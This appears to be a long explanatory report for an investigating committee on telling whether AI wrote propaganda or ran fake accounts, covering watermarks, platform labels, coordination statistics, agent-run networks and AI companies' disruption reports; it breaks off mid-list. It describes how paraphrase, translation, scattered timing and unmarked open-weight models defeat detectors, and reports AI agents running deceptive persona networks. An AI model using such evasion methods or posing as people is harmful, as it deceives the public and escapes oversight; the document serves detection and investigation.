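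The best independent check so far partly supports that. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools on 21 September 2026. Fifteen had a machine-readable mark. The team uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloaded copies where the platforms allowed it. Most of the marks were gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still read their own. The test covered one upload and one download about a day apart, so it shows little about a picture that people have shared, cropped and photographed off a screen for a year.

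Whether a watermark survives also depends on the platform. *Stego Battlefield* (2026) tested data hidden in images, a technique related to watermarking. The data could be recovered from pictures posted on X and Instagram, which had added no compression of their own, but Facebook's compression destroyed it every time. If the same profile photo appeared on both Facebook and Instagram, the committee should test the Instagram copy first.

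If the committee finds a SynthID watermark, a generator using SynthID probably made or altered the picture. Not finding one would be almost no evidence either way, because many generators don't use SynthID. In the September test, files from the video tool Luma had only a visible logo, which an operator can crop out.

### What platforms strip and what they show

Platforms read some marks when a file is uploaded, partly to decide whether to show users an "AI" label, and then mostly discard them. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that four platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%). Instagram labelled 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59% and X 41%. TikTok and YouTube say they read C2PA records, but neither labelled the OpenAI files, whose C2PA records the researchers could verify.

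Earlier audits found lower rates. Indicator's first audit, published in October 2025, covered 516 posts and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content. In its second audit, in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

Instagram's labelling may have improved between March and September, or the results may differ because the tests used different files. Indicator used only Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. IPTC, a standards body for news media, noted that Meta's generator used a metadata field to record that a file was AI-generated, and that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently weren't reading that field. Either way, an investigator studying a post from March shouldn't assume that the platform would have labelled it at September's rate.

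Nobody had tried to disguise these test files. Rijsbosch and colleagues also checked 500 real posts by hand, most of them found through searches on subjects such as war, floods and elections. Only 33% of the posts they judged to be deepfakes on sensitive subjects had a label from the platform, and the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

A screenshot without an AI label is not evidence that a person made the picture. The post may have had a label that the screenshot didn't capture, because Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in the description, one or two taps away. The committee could ask the platform for its internal records instead. A platform that labels automatically has to examine each file on upload, and its records may still include a finding that is missing from the public copy. TikTok also writes its own AI label into downloaded files, so a video that an islander saved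 during the campaign could still contain it.

### Counting favoured words

Text that someone copies and pastes has no metadata and no pixels, so the mark has to lie in the words. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, describe a well-known method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Before the model picks each token, the software uses the previous token to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then nudges the model towards green words. Readers notice nothing, but software that sorts the words in the same way can count how many are green. The test is:

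*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

*G* is the number of green words, *T* is the length of the text, and γ is the share of green words expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green words, and the bottom is the size of a typical chance fluctuation. With γ at 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 words should have about 100 green words, give or take 7.

| Text | Green words | *z* | Chance that an unmarked text scores this high |
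|---|---|---|---|
| 200-word article | 140 | 5.7 | About 1 in 130 million |
| 25-word post with the same 70% share | 17.5 on average | 2.0 | About 1 in 44 |
| The 200-word article after heavy editing | 110 | 1.4 | About 1 in 13 |

A score of 5.7 is strong evidence of a watermark. A score of 2.0 is a reason to look further, but an investigator who used it as the cutoff for 100,000 unmarked posts would wrongly flag about 2,300 of them. Tamim and Khan used a cutoff of 4, which a 25-word post reaches only if at least 23 of its words are green. If 70% of the words in a text of *T* words are green, *z* equals 0.4 × √*T*, so the text needs 100 words to reach 4.

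Investigators can pool short posts. Eight different 25-word posts with the same share of green words would together score 5.7, but that score applies to the set, and a person may still have written one or two of the posts. The posts must also differ from each other. If eight personas paste the same sentence, the software counts the same 25 words eight times, which inflates the score.

Heavy editing dilutes the watermark's pattern. An investigator would expect the number of green words to fall from 140 to 110 if only a quarter of the original choices survived and chance decided the rest. In this method, each word determines the lists for the next one, so replacing a word also disrupts the test for the word after it.

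Companies now use a gentler kind of watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a form of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's text watermarking method, one of a family that dates back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The model still chooses at random among suitable words, with no favoured list, but a secret key and the preceding few words determine the random number. Someone with the key can check whether the words match the choices it would have produced.

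Detecting a watermark still requires enough text. The watermark is also weaker where the model has little choice of words, as in names, facts and quotations, so a *Courier* article full of port tonnages would carry a weaker one than an angry opinion column of the same length. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the main guide to what companies must do, exempts very short text from watermarking. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) gives the threshold as 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Most social media posts are shorter than that.

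### Paraphrase and translation

A text watermark survives copying, pasting and light editing, according to Anthropic. It does badly against rewriting. Tamim and Khan used each of three methods to generate 30 marked texts of about 50 tokens. The detectors missed 70%, 83% and 80% of the unedited texts. High miss rates are likely at that length because, with γ at 0.5, a 50-token text needs 40 green tokens to pass a cutoff of 4.

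The researchers then had a small language model paraphrase the texts. Among the texts that the detectors had caught, paraphrasing removed the mark from all 100 for the first method, all 41 for the second and 58 of 59 for the third. The texts were short, the models were small, and the third method was an open-source version of SynthID-Text. Google's own system might do better, so these figures are best read as a warning about short text.

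Larger tests found similar but less extreme results. Tamim and Khan cite WaterPark, a 2025 comparison of ten watermarking methods, in which the detection rate for SynthID fell from 99.8% on unaltered text to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation. One pass through ChatGPT lowered every method's detection rate below 30%. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports that a newer design still detected 34.9% of paraphrased texts from one model and 57.0% from another, while flagging at most 1.1% of paraphrased texts without the watermark. *VOW* (2026) reports that none of the methods it tested remained reliably detectable after paraphrasing.

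Operators can remove watermarks without meaning to. Networks such as CopyCop produce many of their articles by rewriting other outlets' stories. Even if one of those stories had started with a commercial chatbot's watermark, little of the watermark would remain in the version a fake newspaper published.

### Marks in the wrong place

Some text carries a watermark for innocent reasons. If an islander writes a letter against the port and has Claude translate it, the translation is watermarked throughout because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same problem for press officers who only want a human draft cleaned up. Anthropic thinks light proofreading will usually change too few words for the watermark to be detected, but it says the test can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.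 A committee that finds a watermark should report that the model probably processed the text.

Someone may also have forged the mark. MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) reported that researchers at ETH Zürich could pass text off as watermarked about 80% of the time and remove a watermark about 85% of the time. TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them* describes a study, led by computer scientist Soheil Feizi, that removed watermarks from AI images and added them to human-made ones. Both studies predate the systems now in use, so their success rates may not carry over, but people still have a motive to forge marks. A campaigner could make a genuine photograph of oil in the harbour look fake by putting an AI mark on it and inviting journalists to test it.

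Text can also appear watermarked by chance or because of a model's training data. The open-source SynthID-Text detector flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased versions of human-written texts (5.4%), including a standard typing-test sentence. Moving its cutoff by a tenth reversed 93.6% of its classifications. Tamim and Khan also cite research in which a model trained on another model's watermarked output picked up traces of the watermark, so a positive result may not identify the model that wrote the text.

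A signed provenance record and a watermark on the same file can corroborate each other. Forgery is much less likely if the record names an image generator and the pixels also carry its maker's watermark. A conflict between the two gives an investigator a concrete reason to investigate further. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) studied such conflicts using 500 watermarked images whose signed manifests presented them as human-edited.

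### Checking a mark years later

A signed record depends on a certificate, and certificates expire. If the signer also obtained a time-stamp from a trusted service, software can confirm that the certificate was valid when the record was signed. Without a time-stamp, the software can only check whether the certificate is valid today, so a genuine record may fail the check a few years later. A company can also revoke a certificate, as Nikon did. The committee should therefore check any surviving manifest now and save the file, the result, the date and the software version.

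Reading a watermark depends on the company that holds the key. If the company closes or changes its system, the watermark may remain in the picture with nobody able to read it. The EU's marking code tries to prevent this by letting signatories retire a detector only if they replace it with one that still recognises older marks. A signatory that stops offering its own detector without a replacement must hand it to the authorities. These rules are good but new, and they don't bind companies that haven't signed. They also don't help if a key leaks. Anyone might then be able to produce the mark, so a detection result from before the leak would be stronger evidence than a later one.

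Access to detectors is also limited. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for the detection tools that new laws require. Seven of the thirteen AI companies they examined appeared to have no public detector, and only one of the detectors they could test recognised every image from its own company's generator. The marking code lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts because text detection is less reliable. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that Anthropic's text detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. A parliamentary committee isn't among these examples, so it might have to work through a newspaper or a university.

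Each company's watermark detector recognises only its own system's marks. IPTC (2026) points out that fact-checkers have to try one detector after another until the industry connects them. The marking code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. It also entitles users to a digitally signed result containing a hash of the tested content and a time-stamp. The committee should ask for this result every time, because it ties the verdict to an exact file. Signatories must delete the submitted content after the check, so the committee needs to keep its own copy.

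A search for a watermark will usually find nothing, which doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. Suppose an investigator thinks a person and a model are equally likely to have written an article, and that only 10% of similar AI-written articles would still have a detectable mark. Finding no mark lowers the probability of AI authorship from 50% to about 47%. If 95% of those articles would have kept their marks, finding none would lower it to about 5%. But she can rarely claim a figure near 95%, because she would have to know which model the operator used, that it was marking text on that date, and that nobody had rewritten the output.

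The *Courier* fails on the second of these. If the committee is working in December 2026, the vote took place that April, before most companies marked their text. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) compared seven AI companies in July 2025 and found that only Google DeepMind was using a text watermark. Anthropic has since added watermarks to many older Claude models, but the text those models wrote earlier remains unmarked. Unless the author used Google's Gemini, the committee can expect to find no watermark in the 138 articles without prompt leaks, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

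### The law in December 2026

Since August 2026, the law has required many AI companies to mark what their systems produce. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act and China's labelling rules all require this, but they differ in what they cover.

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for the marking of output from older systems | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
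| Who must mark | Providers of generative AI systems | Providers with more than 1 million monthly users | Providers of AI generation services |
| What they must mark | Images, audio, video and text | Images, audio and video | Images, audio, video and text |
| Public detector | Required; the code allows limits for text | Required, free of charge | No general requirement |
| Logs of users | No requirement | No requirement | At least six months, for material released without a visible label |

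The EU's marking rules reach furthest. Providers that fail to mark their output risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The marking code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. It calls for both a signed record and an invisible watermark on most files, and for only a watermark on plain text, which can't hold metadata. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories for the part that covers providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which makes Grok, are not on the list, although the law applies to any company that offers a generative AI system in the EU.

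Article 50 also requires people who use these systems to disclose deepfakes. They must disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest too, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt. If an outlet like the *Courier* published AI-written articles in the EU today, it would have to disclose them or show that it had a responsible editor, and an invented editor would almost certainly not qualify. An investigator might therefore prove a breach of the disclosure rule without proving who paid for the campaign, but she would first have to show that AI wrote the text.

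California's law is narrower because it doesn't cover text. It could still help with fake faces and videos, because the hidden mark must include, as far as is technically feasible, the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. If the provider still had the matching record, investigators could use the identifier to trace a picture to an account. Under a 2025 amendment, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find in files and stop knowingly stripping it from 1 January 2027. Investigators of campaigns after that date may have more to work with than the September 2026 tests suggest.

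All of these laws depend on a company controlling the model. An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can use one that adds no marks, and can choose a version someone has already modified, as CopyCop's operators seem to have done. For open-source systems, the marking code calls only for publishers to warn users against removing metadata marks.

China's rules are the only ones of the three that require providers to keep logs. Chinese providers must put visible labels on much of their output and hidden ones in the metadata, and platforms must check uploads for them. A user can ask for material without the visible label. The provider may agree after telling the user that they are then responsible for labelling it, but it must log who received the material and keep that log for at least six months. The EU's marking code makes logging optional and explicitly excludes any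 general commitment to keep prompts. If the *Courier*'s author had obtained unlabelled pictures from a Chinese service in the last week before the vote, the provider could lawfully have deleted the log about two months before the committee asked its first question.

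## How can investigators tell that software or AI agents ran the accounts?

A prompt leak or a watermark can show that a model wrote a post, but a person may still have pasted it into an account by hand. Software can also publish text that people wrote. To learn how the *Courier*'s 300 promoters worked, the committee has to look at what the accounts did. The student's spreadsheet lists their opening dates and posting times, which is enough to start.

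### From a shared trace to a cluster

Coordination analysis begins with one kind of trace, such as a link, image, phrase or posting time. The investigator links accounts that share the trace and counts how often each pair does so. She then works out how much overlap chance would produce and drops the links it can explain. The remaining links join some of the accounts into clusters, and she reads through each cluster to find out what it is.

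Most mistakes happen in the comparison with chance. Suppose two strangers each post ten times a day, at random moments, for 30 days. That makes 300 posts each in 43,200 minutes. Around every post by one stranger there is a two-minute window, one minute before and one after, in which a post by the other would fall within 60 seconds. The expected number of coincidences is:

300 × 300 × 2 / 43,200 ≈ 4.2

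If the two accounts posted within 60 seconds of each other 60 times, the pattern would need an explanation. Ten times is weaker evidence when the investigator is comparing many accounts. A given pair of unrelated accounts would reach ten only about 1% of the time, but 300 accounts form 44,850 pairs, and about 470 of those would reach ten by chance. The investigator would have to set the threshold at 16 matches to expect fewer than one false pair.

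Real people don't post at random times, which raises the baseline. If both strangers post only during the same eight hours of the day, the expected number triples to 12.5. Shared news raises it further. If, on ten of the thirty evenings, each of them publishes half of the day's posts in the twenty minutes after a televised debate about the port, the expected number is about 36. With twenty such evenings it is 59, and the suspicious pair may just be two islanders who watch the same programme.

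Real news shocks can be larger than that. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Iran and Israel, the channels published 10,201 messages about the region's conflicts, ten times the daily median for that summer. When two channels both post ten times as often, the number of times their posts coincide by chance rises a hundredfold.

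Antonakaki and Ioannidis correct for volume by dividing the number of matches between two channels by the square root of the product of their post counts. Before this correction, big news channels ranked as more suspicious than fake ones, because outlets that cover the same events inevitably publish similar things. But dividing by volume doesn't remove matches caused by a debate that everybody watched. To account for those, the student needs to know how ordinary islanders behaved at the same hours. She could check how quickly genuine No voters shared the official No campaign's links on the eleven evenings when the *Courier*'s promoters shared theirs almost at once.

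Opening dates need the same care. Of the 300 accounts, 260 opened within the same nine days. If the accounts had opened evenly over five years, only one or two would have opened in any nine days. However, the platform may have chosen which accounts to remove partly by their opening dates. If so, the pattern comes from the selection, and the committee can't count it as separate confirmation.

Even when chance can't explain a cluster, the accounts may be innocent, because not all coordinated patterns come from manipulation (*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, 2026). Fan clubs, unions and party volunteers also coordinate what they post and when, so the committee still needs signs of pretence.

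### When every post has different wording

Copied text used to be the easiest trace to follow, but a model can now reword the same message for every account at almost no cost. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes a network of at least 400 accounts on X that did this, mostly in support of Donald Trump's second administration. Many of the accounts praised the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, in slightly different sentences that repeatedly used the words "honest" and "transparent". Alethea, which sells software that detects coordinated posting, acknowledged that the rewording made the wider network harder to find.

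Other evidence was more reliable. Most of the accounts had opened in batches on the same dates, and no major news event explained those dates. Some shared a profile photo. They published only replies, often 5 to 15 minutes after the original post. Nearly all the activity fell between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Eastern time, and it almost stopped on weekends, when real political enthusiasts have more time to post. This schedule suggests paid staff or software on a timer, but Alethea's evidence doesn't settle which. Its report also doesn't compare the network with a group of ordinary Trump supporters.

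Exact timing would have been little help here. The network averaged 390 posts a day, or about one per account. At that rate, two unrelated accounts would post within 60 seconds of each other about once every two years, but 400 accounts form 79,800 pairs. Over the 90 days that Alethea measured, chance alone would produce around 10,000 near-simultaneous pairs of posts.

The evidence for AI is weaker than the evidence for coordination. One account posted what looked like a chatbot's error message, and Alethea got Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce the same words in some of its attempts. When Alethea asked Gemini where the message came from, it named Google's models, but that is very weak evidence because a chatbot has no record of what it wrote for other people. The accounts also split in July 2025, after the Justice Department said it would not release a "client list" belonging to Jeffrey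 Epstein. Some defended the decision and others attacked Trump over it. Alethea thinks the model was following opinion online instead of a script. That is plausible, but an operator with two sets of instructions could have caused the same split. Alethea did not identify who ran the network.

Investigators of real networks rarely learn how many accounts they missed, so Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted invented campaigns in the real Telegram data. Each campaign had 5 to 20 fake channels, which published ten ordinary posts a day as cover along with posts that pushed a fictional claim. Antonakaki and Ioannidis then tested five ways of finding the fake channels. The scores below are AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

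| Trace | Campaign it finds | AUC | What defeats or weakens it | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every channel posts the same words | 1.00 | A new paraphrase for each channel | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared link | Every post carries the same link | 1.00 | Leaving out the link | No better than guessing |
| Timing | All channels post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Spreading posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
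| Similar words | Paraphrases that repeat an invented name | 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims with no distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts per channel a day | 1.00 | One vague post per channel a day | 0.87–0.94 |

Comparing meaning worked even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English, so translation doesn't hide a busy campaign. But the last score in the table overstates the detector's performance. In a quiet campaign, at most one of the ten most suspicious channels was fake. In the hardest case, catching eight of the ten fakes meant also flagging about 17% of the real channels, or around 30. The detector wrongly flagged 30% of the channels devoted to "alternative" geopolitics, 27% of those aligned with Iran and 16% of the pro-Russian ones, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small,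 so the percentages are rough. Outlets that relay the same news agencies get flagged as a campaign, so a committee that published the detector's results would accuse some political communities far more often than others.

The fake channels were only two weeks old, and none of the five methods used opening dates, which might have exposed them. Opening dates would be less useful in real investigations, because operators can use old accounts.

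Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside a simulated Telegram in which AI agents played all the channels, and every method failed there. The agents playing ordinary channels wrote such similar posts that their similarity scores were about 40 times higher than those of the real channels. If ordinary users come to write more of their posts with the same few models, posts on real platforms could also become more alike. Some of the ordinary agents in the simulation also repeated the campaign's claims in their own words, and the detector flagged many of them as members of the campaign, a problem that applies today. In the port case, an islander whom the *Courier* had persuaded might look much like one of its personas.

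Agents can also coordinate without anyone directing them. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network of 50 agents. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the rest played ordinary users. When the ten didn't know who their teammates were, 82% of their re-shares went to each other's posts. Once they knew, the figure rose to 96%. Regular strategy discussions didn't raise it further (94%), but they did make the agents' choices of which posts to re-share more similar.

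This means late investigators may have no schedule or list of orders to find. But the campaign agents still left traces. Their posts scored about 0.9 for similarity, against about 0.6 for the ordinary agents, and they were around three times as likely to re-share the same posts. They also followed each other more once they knew their teammates. Orlando and colleagues did not test whether a detector could find these traces in a real platform's traffic, and nobody had told their agents to hide. Investigators can use follower lists and re-shares only if somebody saved them before the accounts vanished.

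Operators seem to be moving from highly repetitive comments to more varied AI-generated ones. In *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media*, Tseng, Fernandez Toledano and colleagues (2026) studied Russian-run bots that commented on Moldovan Telegram channels before the 2025 election. They note that the operation appeared to have made this change over the previous year.

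### Person, script or agent?

People, simple scripts or AI agents can run coordinated accounts. A script repeats what somebody programmed, while an agent reads a post and writes a reply. From the outside, both look like accounts that post a lot.

| Sign | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Long, different posts less than a second apart | Software submitted them | A person who wrote them earlier and queued them |
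| Nearly equal gaps between posts | A timer | An honest news feed |
| Quick replies to new posts at all hours | Software watching for posts | Staff working in shifts |
| A chatbot's error message | A model wrote the post and nobody checked it | A careless person pasting replies |
| Opinions that swing with the news | A model responding to what it reads | People changing their minds |

Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only, shows how easily timing can mislead. Since every account was meant to be an agent, the question was which agents had a person directing them. Many ran on OpenClaw, a free program that wakes an agent at set intervals to check the site. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, and that a person prompting it would make the intervals uneven. Li measured this with the coefficient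 of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Four gaps of four hours each give 0, while three gaps of ten minutes followed by one of 47.5 hours give about 1.7.

Li classified the 9,838 agents that had enough posts. About 15% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 55% scored above 1, which Li took as a sign of human influence. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found uneven timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of their study. Unlike Li, they attributed it to software acting in bursts.

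The busiest of the 100 agents had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, and no person types that fast. Uneven timing alone is weak evidence, because people and software both work in bursts. A programmer can also set the timing to produce almost any coefficient of variation, and posting at purely random moments gives a value of about 1. Li measured only posts, not comments, which may explain some of the disagreement, but neither team had a list of agents known to be acting alone.

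Li uses a shutdown of Moltbook to check whether uneven posting times indicate human involvement. After a security breach, the site went offline and reset every agent's login. In the first six hours after it came back, 88% of the agents posting had uneven timing, which Li attributes to agents with people behind them returning first because someone had to log them in again. Elsewhere in the paper, Li reports that the share of agents with regular timing jumped to 48% over the three days after the restart, and argues that they needed no manual help and resumed before the humans did. The two percentages cover different periods, so both can be right, but the explanations contradict each other about which agents returned first.

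A very short gap between posts is better evidence, but only of how they were submitted. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes one Moltbook agent that published comments of 500 to 760 characters milliseconds apart. Software certainly submitted those comments, but a person may have decided what they should say. *When Agents Talk* (2026) stresses that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and describes these agents as closer to programmable personas than to independent actors. This helps someone investigating an influence operation, because a person chose the agent's purpose even if the agent chose its own words.

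Agents that post slowly among people are much harder to spot, as an experiment by University of Zurich researchers showed. In November 2024, they began posting AI-written comments on Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum where users invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Over four months they published more than 1,700 comments under invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a rape survivor. For some comments, they first used a model to estimate the reader's age, gender and politics from the reader's old posts. The moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers told them in March 2025, and the moderators told users in April.

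In a draft paper, the researchers wrote that users had never raised concerns that AI might have produced the comments. But the forum's rules told users not to accuse each other of using AI, so people may have had suspicions and kept quiet. Reddit had already removed some of the accounts, but this did not lead the moderators to the experiment. The researchers also read each comment before it was posted, so a person controlled the pace and a test for inhuman speed would have found nothing. Unlike propagandists, the researchers had a professional reason to disclose what they had done eventually, and nobody knows how many similar accounts have never been disclosed.

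### What the Times reported in September 2026

Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, an investigation for The New York Times, that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents to run social media campaigns. The operators downloaded Chinese open-weight models and built agents with them. Hundreds of these agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false political posts. The Times called the campaigns crude. US officials said this was one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating their messages.

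Much of this rests on US officials who weren't authorized to speak publicly and on security researchers who knew of the efforts. They may well be right. Intelligence agencies can see things that outsiders can't, and Meta said in August that malicious operators had built AI into automated systems that need minimal human intervention. But outsiders can't test the Iranian and Chinese cases without account names and posting records, and because the operators used open-weight models, no AI company has logs that would help. Other outlets repeated the story, but coverage such as The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) summarizes the Times and doesn't independently confirm it.

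The Israeli case has better evidence because one of the companies admitted giving accounts to AI agents. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the *New York Times* investigation, the Tel Aviv company IntelEye ran about 1,000 fake accounts that posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli elections. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told the Times that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, but that only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement, without much success. Sellek said the work was defensive research into how people could misuse such models, and that IntelEye doesn't run influence campaigns.

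The company's claim about the 10,000 accounts is believable because it had little to gain by inventing them. Its explanation of their purpose is self-serving and can't be confirmed or refuted from the posts, because a company might publish on both sides either as an experiment or for a client who wanted Israelis to quarrel.

IntelEye's method would also have defeated some of the tests above. Bought accounts can have scattered opening dates, and an analyst who grouped accounts by what they argued would have split IntelEye's into two hostile camps. Because IntelEye bought its accounts, agents did not handle every stage of the best-documented case in the investigation.

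Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication less slop* gives a reason not to generalise. The company, a contractor that tracks Russian and Chinese accounts, found that the accounts' posting volume halved between 2024 and 2026. It estimated that each country had between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts on X, and judged that operators were not widely using agents to create new ones. These findings cover only accounts that the company recognised as fake, so the decline could also mean that operators had become better at avoiding recognition. They don't cover Iran or private firms.

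### AI tools that investigate

AI agents can also do some of the investigating. Tseng and colleagues gave a system built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 two datasets: 774 X accounts, most of them part of Chinese operations against the exiled businessman Guo Wengui, and almost 600,000 comments from the Moldovan Telegram channels. In each round, the system picked a technique from DISARM, a public catalogue of influence methods, and formed a hypothesis about it. It then wrote database queries to test the hypothesis and recorded what it found. The whole run took about 35 minutes of computing time and cost $11.40.

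The system produced 84 claims, for example, that accounts opened in a certain month belonged to the operation. The researchers turned each claim into a rule, applied it to every account and compared the result with labels from the platform or from human analysts. To pass, a claim had to state a clear threshold. The odds that a matching account was fake also had to be at least three times the odds for other accounts, with less than a 5% probability that chance alone would produce a link that strong. Only 24 claims passed, and human experts then reviewed them.

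The experts found the tool useful. On Telegram, it identified more than 30 accounts with bot-like behaviour that the original human investigation had missed. But it missed some things the humans had noticed, including accounts that kept posting links to the same AI-made videos. On X, it did not detect that pairs of accounts were repeatedly retweeting the same posts within minutes of each other.

Its best finding on X was that 97% of accounts opened in August 2018 belonged to the operation. But 80% of all accounts in that dataset did, so an account picked at random would have belonged to the operation four times out of five. If only 1% of the accounts had belonged to it, as might happen in an ordinary debate, the same clue would have correctly identified an operation account only about once in thirteen times.

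The referendum committee has a harder problem than the researchers, who could throw out the 60 failed claims only by checking them against labelled accounts. Without labels, they would have had 84 claims and no easy way to tell which were sound. The committee has 300 accounts that the platform judged fake. It could mix 50 of them with 1,000 ordinary islanders' accounts, give the tool the other 250 as examples, and count how many of the 50 the tool finds and how many islanders' accounts it flags. Even a good score would show only that the tool can reproduce the platform's judgement, including its mistakes. The committee should also publish the queries so that both campaigns can run them on accounts they choose.

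## What do AI companies' reports on disrupted operations establish?

All the committee's tests so far start from what the *Courier* and its promoters showed the public. If the *Courier*'s author used a commercial chatbot, the company that runs it may have seen the articles being written. OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other companies ban users who run influence operations and then publish reports about them. For someone investigating after an operation has ended, one of these reports may be the only account of how the operators made their material.

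An AI company can see a user's prompts, the model's replies, intermediate drafts and uploaded files. It also sees when users log in and through which network, but users in Russia and China generally hide their location with VPNs because OpenAI doesn't allow access from either country.

These records can establish intent that outsiders could only guess at. In a case nicknamed "No Bell", OpenAI saw a user, probably working from Russia, write articles about African politics, sometimes following Russian-language instructions that the user attributed to a manager. One article argued that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user told ChatGPT that the aim was to antagonise Donald Trump's team. In "Trolling Stone", a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, a user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT to help carry out orders that required each fake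 account to post 20 times a day.

### From a chat to a public post

To connect a chat with a campaign, a company's investigators search social media and news sites for text that the model produced. The strength of a match depends mainly on its length. If each new run of the same prompt had an even chance of repeating each word, a five-word comment would recur once in 32 runs and a 25-word comment once in about 34 million. The real odds vary from word to word, but a match on a short comment like "totally agree with this" is almost worthless as evidence, and a match on a full paragraph is very strong evidence.

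To establish that its model wrote a post, a company also needs logs in which the model produced the text before anyone posted it. People paste published posts into chatbots to translate or summarise them, so a text can appear in the logs because it was already public.

Operators sometimes edit the text before publishing it, so it no longer matches the model's output exactly. The "No Bell" user asked for articles without em-dashes, because readers associate them with AI. One article on a Ghanaian news site matched ChatGPT's version except that somebody had deleted the dashes, leaving a garbled sentence. The garbling makes the match more convincing, since a human author would have had little reason to write the sentence that way.

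A match between a chatbot's output and a posted text proves that AI wrote that one text, but the chatbot user may not have controlled the account that posted it. They may have sold the text or sent it to a colleague.

In "Fish Food", the published text came from users linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One of them asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The chat was private, so somebody must have distributed the tweets to those accounts, but OpenAI couldn't establish how. The accounts that posted Rybar's texts declared no connection with it, and they seem to have also posted material that ChatGPT had not written.

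The six tweets also allow a rare comparison, because the same prompt and model produced them all. The most successful, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, got over 150,000 views, and the least successful, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. The gap fits OpenAI's view that an account's popularity matters more than AI authorship. But the larger account had about 725 times as many followers and about 2,600 times as many views, so something else probably helped, perhaps the wording, the timing or X's recommendations, though six tweets are too few to tell.

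On Telegram, four accounts posted texts from another batch, and two of the posts quoted the other two. To a reader, the channels would have appeared to be responding to each other, but one prompt had produced both sides of the exchange.

The same user had ChatGPT edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, and translate a list of services that Rybar could sell. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these pitches. The pitches are good evidence of what somebody wanted to sell, but they don't show that anyone bought it.

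### The plan that ChatGPT refused

The Chinese case in the same report, "Cyber Special Operations", has no text matches at all. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister that month. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The user's plan had six parts:

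- negative comments about Takaichi
- complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents about immigration policy
- anger over the cost of living
- accusations of far-right sympathies
- anger over American tariffs
- cheerful posts about life in Inner Mongolia

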